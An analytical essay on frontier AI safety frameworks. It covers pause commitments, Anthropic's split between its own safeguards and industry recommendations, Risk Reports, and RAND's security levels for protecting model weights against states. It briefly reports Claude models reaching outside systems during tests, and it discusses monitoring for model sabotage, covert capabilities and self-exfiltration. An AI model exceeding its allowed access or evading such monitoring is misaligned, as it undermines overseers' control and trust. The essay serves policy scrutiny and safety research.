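Karnofsky objects to a binding pause mainly because a company that stops alone may not make anyone safer. He believes that some developers not far behind the leaders would welcome the chance to overtake them, and that a pause at Anthropic would probably help those developers recruit and raise money. GovAI reports a similar argument from Anthropic, which fears that less responsible developers would take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, has said that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

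Karnofsky doubts that the race between AI companies is now a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down but none will go first. He thinks some companies do not want a general slowdown. He also doubts that a company could make a good promise to pause that depends on what its rivals do. The company would need to know how well its rivals protect their models and what their unreleased systems can do, and it usually does not.

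This objection has some force, but it can excuse almost anything. Thezvi worries that a company could point to a worse competitor no matter how dangerous its own next model was. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, complains that Anthropic treats political support for a slowdown as outside its control, and wants its chief executive to say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky does say that companies cannot handle this alone, and he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

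This reflects a disagreement about how much an incomplete safeguard helps. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky rejects what he calls a "logistic success curve", the idea that disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become far better than anyone is on track to make them. He expects modest improvements to reduce risk modestly. If he is right, a careful company that continues with the best protection available may do some good by taking the place of a careless one. Collman and colleagues think that, with superintelligence, addressing almost all of the catastrophic threats still means losing. If so, the careful company is nearly as dangerous as the careless one and has much less reason to continue.

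The argument for stopping is probably stronger for some requirements than for others, depending on the threat. An incomplete misuse safeguard can frustrate an amateur who gives up after a few attempts, but incomplete security for model weights may do very little against a state that needs to succeed only once. A developer could therefore reasonably promise to pause if it cannot protect its weights from theft, while accepting gradual progress on other requirements.

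### Stopping on weak evidence

Karnofsky also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic spent at least nine months in this zone after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards. He thinks most people would see a pause during this period as a false alarm, and that pausing might do more harm than good. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic could have announced that it was proceeding despite serious danger, but he expects that nobody would have done much in response.

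His argument is about a pause as a signal, so it is weaker against someone who wants the company to pause to avoid imposing the risk itself. An engineer who can't show that a bridge is safe keeps it closed, whether or not the closure persuades other engineers to inspect theirs. Collman and colleagues reason similarly when they say that poor understanding should appear in a risk assessment as high uncertainty. A company that takes this approach has to stop at the beginning of the grey zone, where it can no longer make the case for safety.

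A company that follows this rule may stop unnecessarily. The biological risk that led to ASL-3 might turn out to be small, and a company that had halted over it would have given up money and influence for little safety benefit. Anthropic did not have to choose whether to halt because it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready. It would not have had the safeguards for higher levels, and a strict rule could have required a very long pause based on evidence that remained ambiguous throughout.

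Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He says he has a private document on when one would be called for, and that he might publish a version. He is unwilling to turn it into a commitment because so much depends on the political climate and on what evidence people would find convincing. Habryka, who disagrees with him on much, asked him to make the document public. Even without a commitment, outsiders could compare the document with the company's later decisions.

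### The pauses of 2026

The claim that a developer can always stop also needs testing, because pausing requires money and the consent of people who would rather continue. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like this. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work.

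In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, with the pause to last until the work complied. It also put a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. OpenAI did not place Astra at the Critical level until September 1, so the framework's requirements for that level did not yet formally apply. OpenAI seems to have acted on new internal rules before its published framework required it to.

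OpenAI paused again in September, then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and was still holding the model back in November. Of OpenAI's decisions, this is the closest to the pause that defenders of this view have in mind, because release depended on meeting a standard rather than on a date. But the decision applied to one successor model, and OpenAI said the model had to meet its own safety standards, which may be stricter than its published framework.

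Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks. It later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By then it had dropped its general commitment to pause, so both decisions appear to have been voluntary.

Karnofsky can point out that Anthropic stopped when it saw a reason to, without a rule forcing it to. His critics can answer that Anthropic was evidently able to stop, and that it had chosen to give up the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, says in comments quoted by thezvi that, with one exception he can recall, AI companies have always backed out of expensive safety promises when it was time to keep them. The events of 2026 only partly fit that pattern, because the companies did take some expensive safety measures, though mostly ones they had not promised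 in advance.

Thezvi had said that if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, he would publicly admit he had been wrong to think it would not stop. A few weeks without some training environments probably does not meet that standard. Delaying the next model by six weeks or more comes closer, though that is still short compared with what the old policy might have required.

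### From weeks to years

Karnofsky thought that protecting weights from state-backed attackers could require a pause of years. A two-year pause would be about 52 times as long as OpenAI's two-week stoppage and 17 times as long as a six-week delay. A pause that much longer is probably also a different kind of decision.

During a short pause, a company can keep selling its existing models, keep its staff busy on the missing safeguard, and expect to resume before its rivals have gained much. OpenAI paused even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is evidence that a company will accept some losses even if its rivals don't pause. But during a two-year pause, competitors could release several generations of models, and the paused company might lose the customers and researchers it needed to finish the safeguard.

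Companies are also more likely to pause when they think they know how to fix the problem, so past pauses are mostly evidence about problems with a fix in sight. A company waiting for a research result does not know when it can resume. It would have to tell its investors and employees that the pause might last six months or six years, and none of the 2026 stoppages of known length tested whether a company could do that.

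A large developer can clearly pause for weeks, but a pause of years is untested. To judge whether a developer could sustain a long pause, a rater would need to know how much money it had available without a new model, what it had told its investors, and who could order the pause over the objections of its commercial teams. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances with such a pause in mind, but that promise was no longer in its March 2025 policy, well before the company gave up the commitment to pause.

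## The case for separating what safety requires from what a company will do

If a developer publishes a single list of the safeguards that would keep the risk low, it may promise things it cannot deliver. If it lists only what it can deliver, readers may assume those safeguards are enough to keep the risk low. People who hold the third view want the developer to publish both lists together, one of recommended safeguards and one of what it plans to do. Outsiders could then see how far the plans fall short of the recommendations. They could judge the recommendations by whether they would keep the risk low, and the plans by whether the company can and will carry them out.

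Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what safety requires from what the company will do. Anthropic had concluded that no developer can keep the total risk from AI low by itself, so it stopped promising to do everything that safety requires.

### Two lists in one table

The main part of the policy is a table with four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

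| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
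| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with weight security near SL4 | No prediction |
| Commit sabotage from a position of trust, with access to sensitive systems | Describe the models, the monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Yes, but without a guarantee |
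| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment assessments, better jailbreak-finding, externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models' own goals, probably with weight security near SL4 | No guarantee, though it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk |

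To address the risk of new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security close to SL4, which would protect the weights against state-level attackers, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to meet an ASL-4 standard that it had never clearly defined.

The recommendations are also less concrete than the old safety levels because they no longer list the controls that future models will need. Anthropic found such lists too rigid. It instead asks developers for a strong argument, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would like outside bodies to eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

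The recommendations may also take feasibility into account. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic wants protection even against top-tier states, yet it expects this to mean security around SL4, although RAND's scale reserves SL5 for such attackers. Anthropic says developers would only need to defend against attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might be enough if the most capable states joined such a regime, but otherwise the recommendations may already fall short of what safety requires.

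### Promises that became recommendations

The most important promise that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry is protection against states. Anthropic had also promised an "affirmative case" on misalignment risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund note in their GovAI assessment that it no longer commits to writing one. Anthropic recommends a strong argument at the later threshold for automated research, and its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

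They say that, overall, Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had only been under assessment and had no formal threshold. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no row for cyberattacks, the risk for which OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level in September. Comparing the table's columns therefore reveals gaps only for the risks that Anthropic chose to include.

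### When a competitor's conduct counts

Even the old promises depended partly on competitors. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version broadened this into the escape clause discussed above. OpenAI's framework has included a competitor clause since April 2025. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has presented the security levels in its framework as recommendations to the industry.

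In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its escape clause with promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. One applies if Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Another applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must then match their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.

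Neither promise covers the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

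Anthropic also makes a less demanding commitment, which may therefore matter more often. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment and would like other companies to copy it.

### Reporting the gap

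Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report.

When it introduced the policy, Anthropic said these reports would address any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations. Under the policy's softer wording, Anthropic will discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and, "as relevant", whether the company is meeting the corresponding standard.

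If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and defends its decision to proceed partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, it must also describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing this explanation. These duties replace some of what the old escape clause required.

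Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends the company's view of misalignment risk with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its listed limitations include the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes. This structure at least lets an outsider who disagrees with the conclusion identify the claim they reject.

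The gap may not become visible, though, if Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the relevant threshold. The company has left both lists of safeguards almost unchanged since February, but it has rewritten two of the thresholds. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was originally a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team. Since May, the model has to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the threat better, which may be true, but it also looks harder to reach. In July, the company specified that the part of the automated-research threshold about faster AI progress applies only if progress accelerates overall. A large contribution from AI would not count if other factors slowed progress by as much.

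Outside review can expose disagreements about such judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Because a pause is no longer at stake, Anthropic has less to lose by conceding that they had, but outside reviewers also achieve less by persuading it.

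### The Roadmap after eight months

Anthropic puts its dated plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can update more often than the policy. It describes the contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", following Karnofsky's idea that a goal should be ambitious but achievable. By October 19, 2026, it had completed or retired the five goals discussed above, and Anthropic listed five current ones:

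- a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators, due December 15, 2026
- automated investigations of attacks that use its models, due January 1, 2027
- central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats and suspicious behavior, due January 1, 2027
- a policy framework for the pace of AI development, due January 15, 2027
- a strong majority of a long list of security improvements, due July 1, 2027

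The goals vary a lot in difficulty. Anthropic can meet the goal on the pace of development by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

Anthropic has been fairly candid about changes to its Roadmap. In May, it postponed the first phase of its isolated-network prototype from May 15 to September 30 so that it could work on the security improvements sooner, and said so publicly. Its reasoning on data retention is less convincing. After finishing the promised report, Anthropic began a major project to improve its practices but declined to set a dated goal, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but the Roadmap exists because Anthropic thinks public goals get difficult work done, so outsiders can reasonably ask why this project is different.

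Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main security goal isn't due until July 2027. It has had no dated goal for alignment since it retired its goal on Claude's constitution, though it still promises to keep the public version of the constitution up to date.

Anthropic may already be late on one of the things it promised to do alone. It says it will have central records of AI development when it reaches the automated-research threshold. Those records were still an open goal on October 19, about three weeks before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. If that statement counts as a determination under the policy, Anthropic probably reached the threshold before finishing this work.

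### Whether candor makes up for the lost promises

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave commitments in its policy that it will not follow.

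Anthropic could also have kept a commitment to pause in response to a single threat, such as the theft of a model that could help design new weapons. The case for honesty applies to promises the company expects to break, not to every promise it would find hard to keep.

They also approve of the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release. As of March 2026, they knew of no other frontier developer that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They find the Roadmap reassuring too, because its near-term goals make it easier to assess how realistic Anthropic's plans are than the undefined ASL-4 standard did.

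However, they expect losing the pause commitment to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. They note that a pause would have credibly warned the rest of the world, and they don't think a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high but still defends deployment would cause the same reaction. They also think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation if the underlying problem is that developers need to act together.

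### Recommendations without force

Unless a government or industry body adopts Anthropic's recommendations, they protect people only as far as Anthropic and its competitors choose to follow them. Anthropic responds that it uses them to guide its safety planning and policy work. It has published proposals for governments, and two more are due by mid-January. This is evidence of effort, but a company risks little by recommending expensive rules that seem unlikely to pass.

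Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the company's main policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's table covers whether safety requires a safeguard and whether the company plans to provide it. If Calvin is right, outsiders also need to know whether a government could enforce the safeguard, which the table doesn't cover.

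Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without adopting anything like its Risk Reports. This risk is real, but Anthropic's rewrite would not be its only cause, since OpenAI already had a competitor clause ten months earlier.

OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework will be an important test. The company has since published some of what each list would need. In November, it described its safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, a figure an auditor could check.

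OpenAI's recommendations to the industry are much less definite. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan whose first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not settled the threshold or how a developer would pass, so nobody can yet measure the company's own safeguards against its recommendation.

### Who checks the company's own list

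Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Thezvi makes a similar complaint about the arguments for safety: "They decide what is a good argument." Still, he counts the Risk Reports and the Roadmap among the most important soft commitments, along with the chances for executives, the board and the trustees to veto a big advance in capabilities.

An error that Anthropic disclosed in August shows why self-reporting is a problem even when a company is trying to be honest. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers had not covered some contractor traffic for 11 months. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* gives the dates as May 2025 to April 2026 and says that about 50,000 people took part. Anthropic had believed the safeguard was running.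 When it rechecked the 133 million exchanges, it flagged 1,197 conversations as potentially concerning. It manually reviewed the external cases that were not tests of its defenses and found no clearly concerning use that would have given significant help with a weapon. It still revised its February assessment and raised its estimate of the risk.

Maintaining ASL-3 protections was among the firmest and most achievable promises on Anthropic's own list. In March, Williams and Freund had cited the fact that those protections remained in place as a point in the policy's favor, but they could not have known that part of the protections was off. The lapse did not affect ordinary customers, and Anthropic disclosed it in the kind of report the new policy requires, so the reporting eventually worked. But separating the lists would not have helped anyone find the lapse sooner.

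Anthropic has added some outside checks. About once a year, it will commission a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. It must also obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. That rule did not require METR's review, because Anthropic did not consider the models to be past the threshold. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will also get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. The company can require redactions in predefined categories but cannot forbid publication.

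The number of Anthropic employees who can compare the full Risk Reports with the public versions has probably fallen. Anthropic originally promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but cleared staff who could read the full reports were also one of its safeguards against misleading redactions.

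### A minimum of staff and money

Williams and Freund propose that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its Roadmap. They also suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level. They think such commitments would place a relatively small burden on the company and make it meaningfully more accountable.

Both suggestions suit a list of things a company will do alone. Anthropic might fail to secure its weights because the technology is not ready, or hesitate to pause because its competitors would continue, but neither obstacle would prevent it from assigning people to the work. An auditor could check whether the company meets a minimum headcount or budget without predicting whether the research will succeed.

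Anthropic has shown that it can move staff quickly without a staffing commitment, at least after embarrassing incidents. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security work in August, after Claude models had reached outside systems during tests. One could argue that a staffing minimum is therefore unnecessary, but it would matter more when nothing has gone wrong recently and a product team wants its engineers back.

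Money and staff don't guarantee a safeguard, and a company could meet the minimum by relabeling existing jobs or paying for work that accomplishes little. It also matters whether the minimum applies to each goal or to security as a whole. If Anthropic had promised a fixed number of people for each goal, it might not have been able to shift effort in May from isolated networks to broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. A minimum for security as a whole would have allowed the change, but outsiders would learn less from it about whether any particular safeguard will be ready on time.

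## Whether model weights can be protected against states

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to protect model weights against state attackers and instead recommended such protection for the whole industry. Karnofsky thought the company had no plausible way to provide it within two years without something close to a pause. His assessment covered only Anthropic, and the evidence on whether anyone could do better has changed since RAND first set out what such protection would require.

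RAND (2024) focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes any monitoring on the developer's servers.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine categories, which cover suppliers, buildings and people as well as software. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. The team then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

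RAND based its security levels on these estimates. Each level includes defenses against the attacks that the matching class of attacker could feasibly carry out, plus everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
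| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, several approvals for sensitive actions, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while chips are using them, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
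| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top security level, than about the others. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as a system about which someone could plausibly claim this. A developer could therefore keep a promise to reach SL5 without guaranteeing that its weights were safe.

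The step from SL3 to SL4 is also larger than the numbering makes it look. Eight of the 38 kinds of attack are probably feasible only for attackers as capable as a state agency, so a company that has prepared well for criminals may have no defense against these eight. RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through an employee.

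### What RAND meant by "not possible"

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that putting all its measures in place would likely require help from the national security community. The difficulty was that many of the measures did not exist as products. Someone would have to develop them, and some of the work could take years. RAND was not saying that nobody knew how to do it, because it had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. It also wanted more research and development on how to serve a model to customers while meeting SL5.

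In 2024, reaching SL5 mostly required engineering and construction, and it depended partly on governments. A developer could work toward it but could not honestly promise to reach it soon or on its own.

RAND was less discouraging about the lower levels. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, and many of them understood that organizations of all kinds already had many of the lower-level controls. They disagreed about some details of SL3. SL4 would require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. It also relied partly on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. RAND considered that technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. It didn't call SL4 impossible or claim that any developer had reached it.

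The experts disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anthropic could have kept its old promise if the first group is right, but should never have made it if the second group is.

It is hard to judge from experience whether model weights can be protected against states. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer with no known theft may have good security or may have failed to notice a theft.

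Some of the strongest disagreements were about measures that slow people's work. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. A research company may find it easier to pay for guards and special hardware than to deny most of its researchers access to the model.

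### A plan for 2028 or 2029

The most detailed attempt to make SL5 possible comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is dated March 2026 and was released more widely in May. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

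The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a company could adopt it within six months of deciding to. SL5 costs money and slows research, so a company would not want to adopt it earlier than necessary. But some preparations take years, and the task force concentrates on those in its first draft.

For buildings, for example, the draft borrows from United States rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, with no windows except where safety codes require them. Two authorized people must always be present in the most sensitive areas. A company that has just built an ordinary data center can't easily convert it to meet these requirements.

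Chips are probably harder. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip designers have to include the necessary features before they finalize a design, so a developer has to request them years before buying the chips. At the time of the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor for part of this protection, and vendors' security claims excluded physical attacks. Anthropic and Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, have made some progress on design by publishing principles for running models under confidential computing.

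Staff vetting is the clearest case where money may not be enough. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with reference interviews and intensive monitoring for the most sensitive. Private employers have less power than governments to investigate people, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether the best private vetting would be adequate. If it isn't, companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.

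### Keeping research fast

Karnofsky has argued that the measures needed to protect model weights against the best-resourced states seem incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI quickly. The task force is trying to make the two more compatible.

Under this design, a developer does its research on a network with no outside connection. Smaller enclaves inside that network hold the weights, and the company has to test and sign all code before it runs there. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, but elsewhere on the isolated network, AI models can run experiments on confined machines without full human review. Much of the daily work could continue at close to its normal pace, provided it did not need direct access to the weights.

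The design is more awkward when a company trains one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and the limit on data leaving it is so strict that staff would have to carry large amounts of data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could synchronize once a day this way, but they accept that distributed training may prove infeasible under the limit.

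The draft lists two major uncertainties besides staff vetting. One is whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough to relax the rule about physical media. The other is whether a developer can reliably detect malicious material in data it brings in from outside. The second is an open research problem, so the target date is less certain than a construction schedule. The draft leaves out defenses aimed specifically at a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, although many of the defenses against states would help.

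Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer both contributed to the draft, though they may not agree with all of it. Their companies therefore have good access to advice about which work must start early. I think this weakens any later excuse that a company could not have known when to start.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at AI companies fall short of Security Level 5, and on the default path companies will probably reach it only after AI can automate AI research.

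Others want governments to do more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, to give American companies and the government the option of SL5. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage companies from buying components from China. If programs like these are necessary, whether a developer can keep a promise of SL5 depends on government decisions.

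### Data centers that only run finished models

In August 2026, two years after RAND called SL5 impossible for the time being, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* described an SL5 facility that could be built now. The facility is a data center built specifically for inference, which means running a trained model. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended.

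RAND says developers can build these centers with proven technologies. It also recommends that they begin with detailed design and prototyping, so its claim doesn't rest on a working example. The centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints limit wider use.

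Those constraints are a serious problem for a company that trains and changes its models every day. A finished model's weights stay the same when it answers a question, but during training, thousands of chips repeatedly change the weights and exchange huge amounts of data. Engineers also adjust the code when something goes wrong, and new training data keeps arriving. A facility with fixed software and limited connectivity can't accommodate much of this.

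Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the model that let engineers resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that these copies are portable. Its review of widely used security standards found that they were not designed with AI training in mind. Some monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the volume of traffic inside a training cluster.

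A developer might have copies of the same model in its training cluster, on its research systems, and in the service its customers use. RAND noted in 2024 that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. A developer that put one copy in an SL5 inference center would still have to delete the others or protect them equally well.

A company could finish a model, move the only copy into such a center, and let a small group use it without changing it. This could work well for a model that helps approved biologists but would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It would be much less useful for a model that automates AI research, since the company would want that model to help train its successor. Limited connectivity would also make it hard to serve millions of customers.

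Anthropic's plan to run models in isolated environments, discussed above, is a step in this direction, although the company has not claimed that they would meet SL5. A rater can no longer dismiss every promise of SL5 by quoting the 2024 report. A well-funded developer with time to build might realistically promise to hold one finished model at SL5, but it cannot yet realistically promise to do all its training at that level.

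### What a thief could take besides the weights

Protecting the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is about protecting the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that stole these techniques would still need chips and data, but could skip years of research.

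These insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Limiting how much data leaves a building doesn't stop a researcher from remembering an important idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two highest levels of protection would probably restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help. They advise any company that may eventually want those levels to plan now for the parts that take longest.

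Leaks of training techniques reduce the benefit of weight security against a state that can train its own large models. They matter less with a criminal group, which would find a finished model much more useful than a method for training one. So a developer might reasonably decide that SL5 for its weights is a poor use of effort if its techniques leak anyway, though I doubt this argument justifies leaving the weights exposed to anyone weaker than a state.

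### What developers' frameworks call for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 frameworks and lists weight security as a common element, but the frameworks set different security levels. After Anthropic changed its insider rule in May 2025, the blog AI Lab Watch reviewed the security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that all three planned for only about SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI.

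Google DeepMind recommended security from roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability, with SL4 for models that do AI research largely without humans. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make these plans credible.

OpenAI's framework described a security standard for models at its High level but didn't specify which attackers it should stop. AI Lab Watch thought the measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI left the standard for its Critical level to a later update. When it placed Astra at that level in September 2026, its security practice was probably more advanced than its written framework, but outsiders still could not find in the framework what security a Critical model was supposed to have.

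Anthropic continues to promise its ASL-3 protections and recommends security near SL4 for its two most demanding thresholds. Its old policy promised more. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said an AI able to dramatically accelerate AI progress would require at least protection from state-level thieves, and probably something stronger. It also said it believed its required safeguards as a whole were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

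Karnofsky's pessimism nine months later doesn't contradict this if the work takes longer than two years. But someone who read the policy in May 2025 would not have learned that time was the problem, and the feasibility test should catch omissions like this.

AI Lab Watch called SL3 or SL4 "very inadequate" for AI that greatly accelerates research. It argued that if rivals can steal such a model immediately, its developer can't slow down for safety without losing its lead. But it didn't think strong security was necessary yet, and it didn't expect any company to adopt SL5 alone, because doing so would make the company less competitive. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* similarly says that SL3 is appropriate for the models of its time and that assurance of safety would require SL5. It adds that even a careful company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, because less careful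 companies would overtake it.

AI Lab Watch wanted companies to prepare so that they could adopt SL5, and to say publicly what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors. Anthropic now does part of this in its recommendations.

### The insider exception

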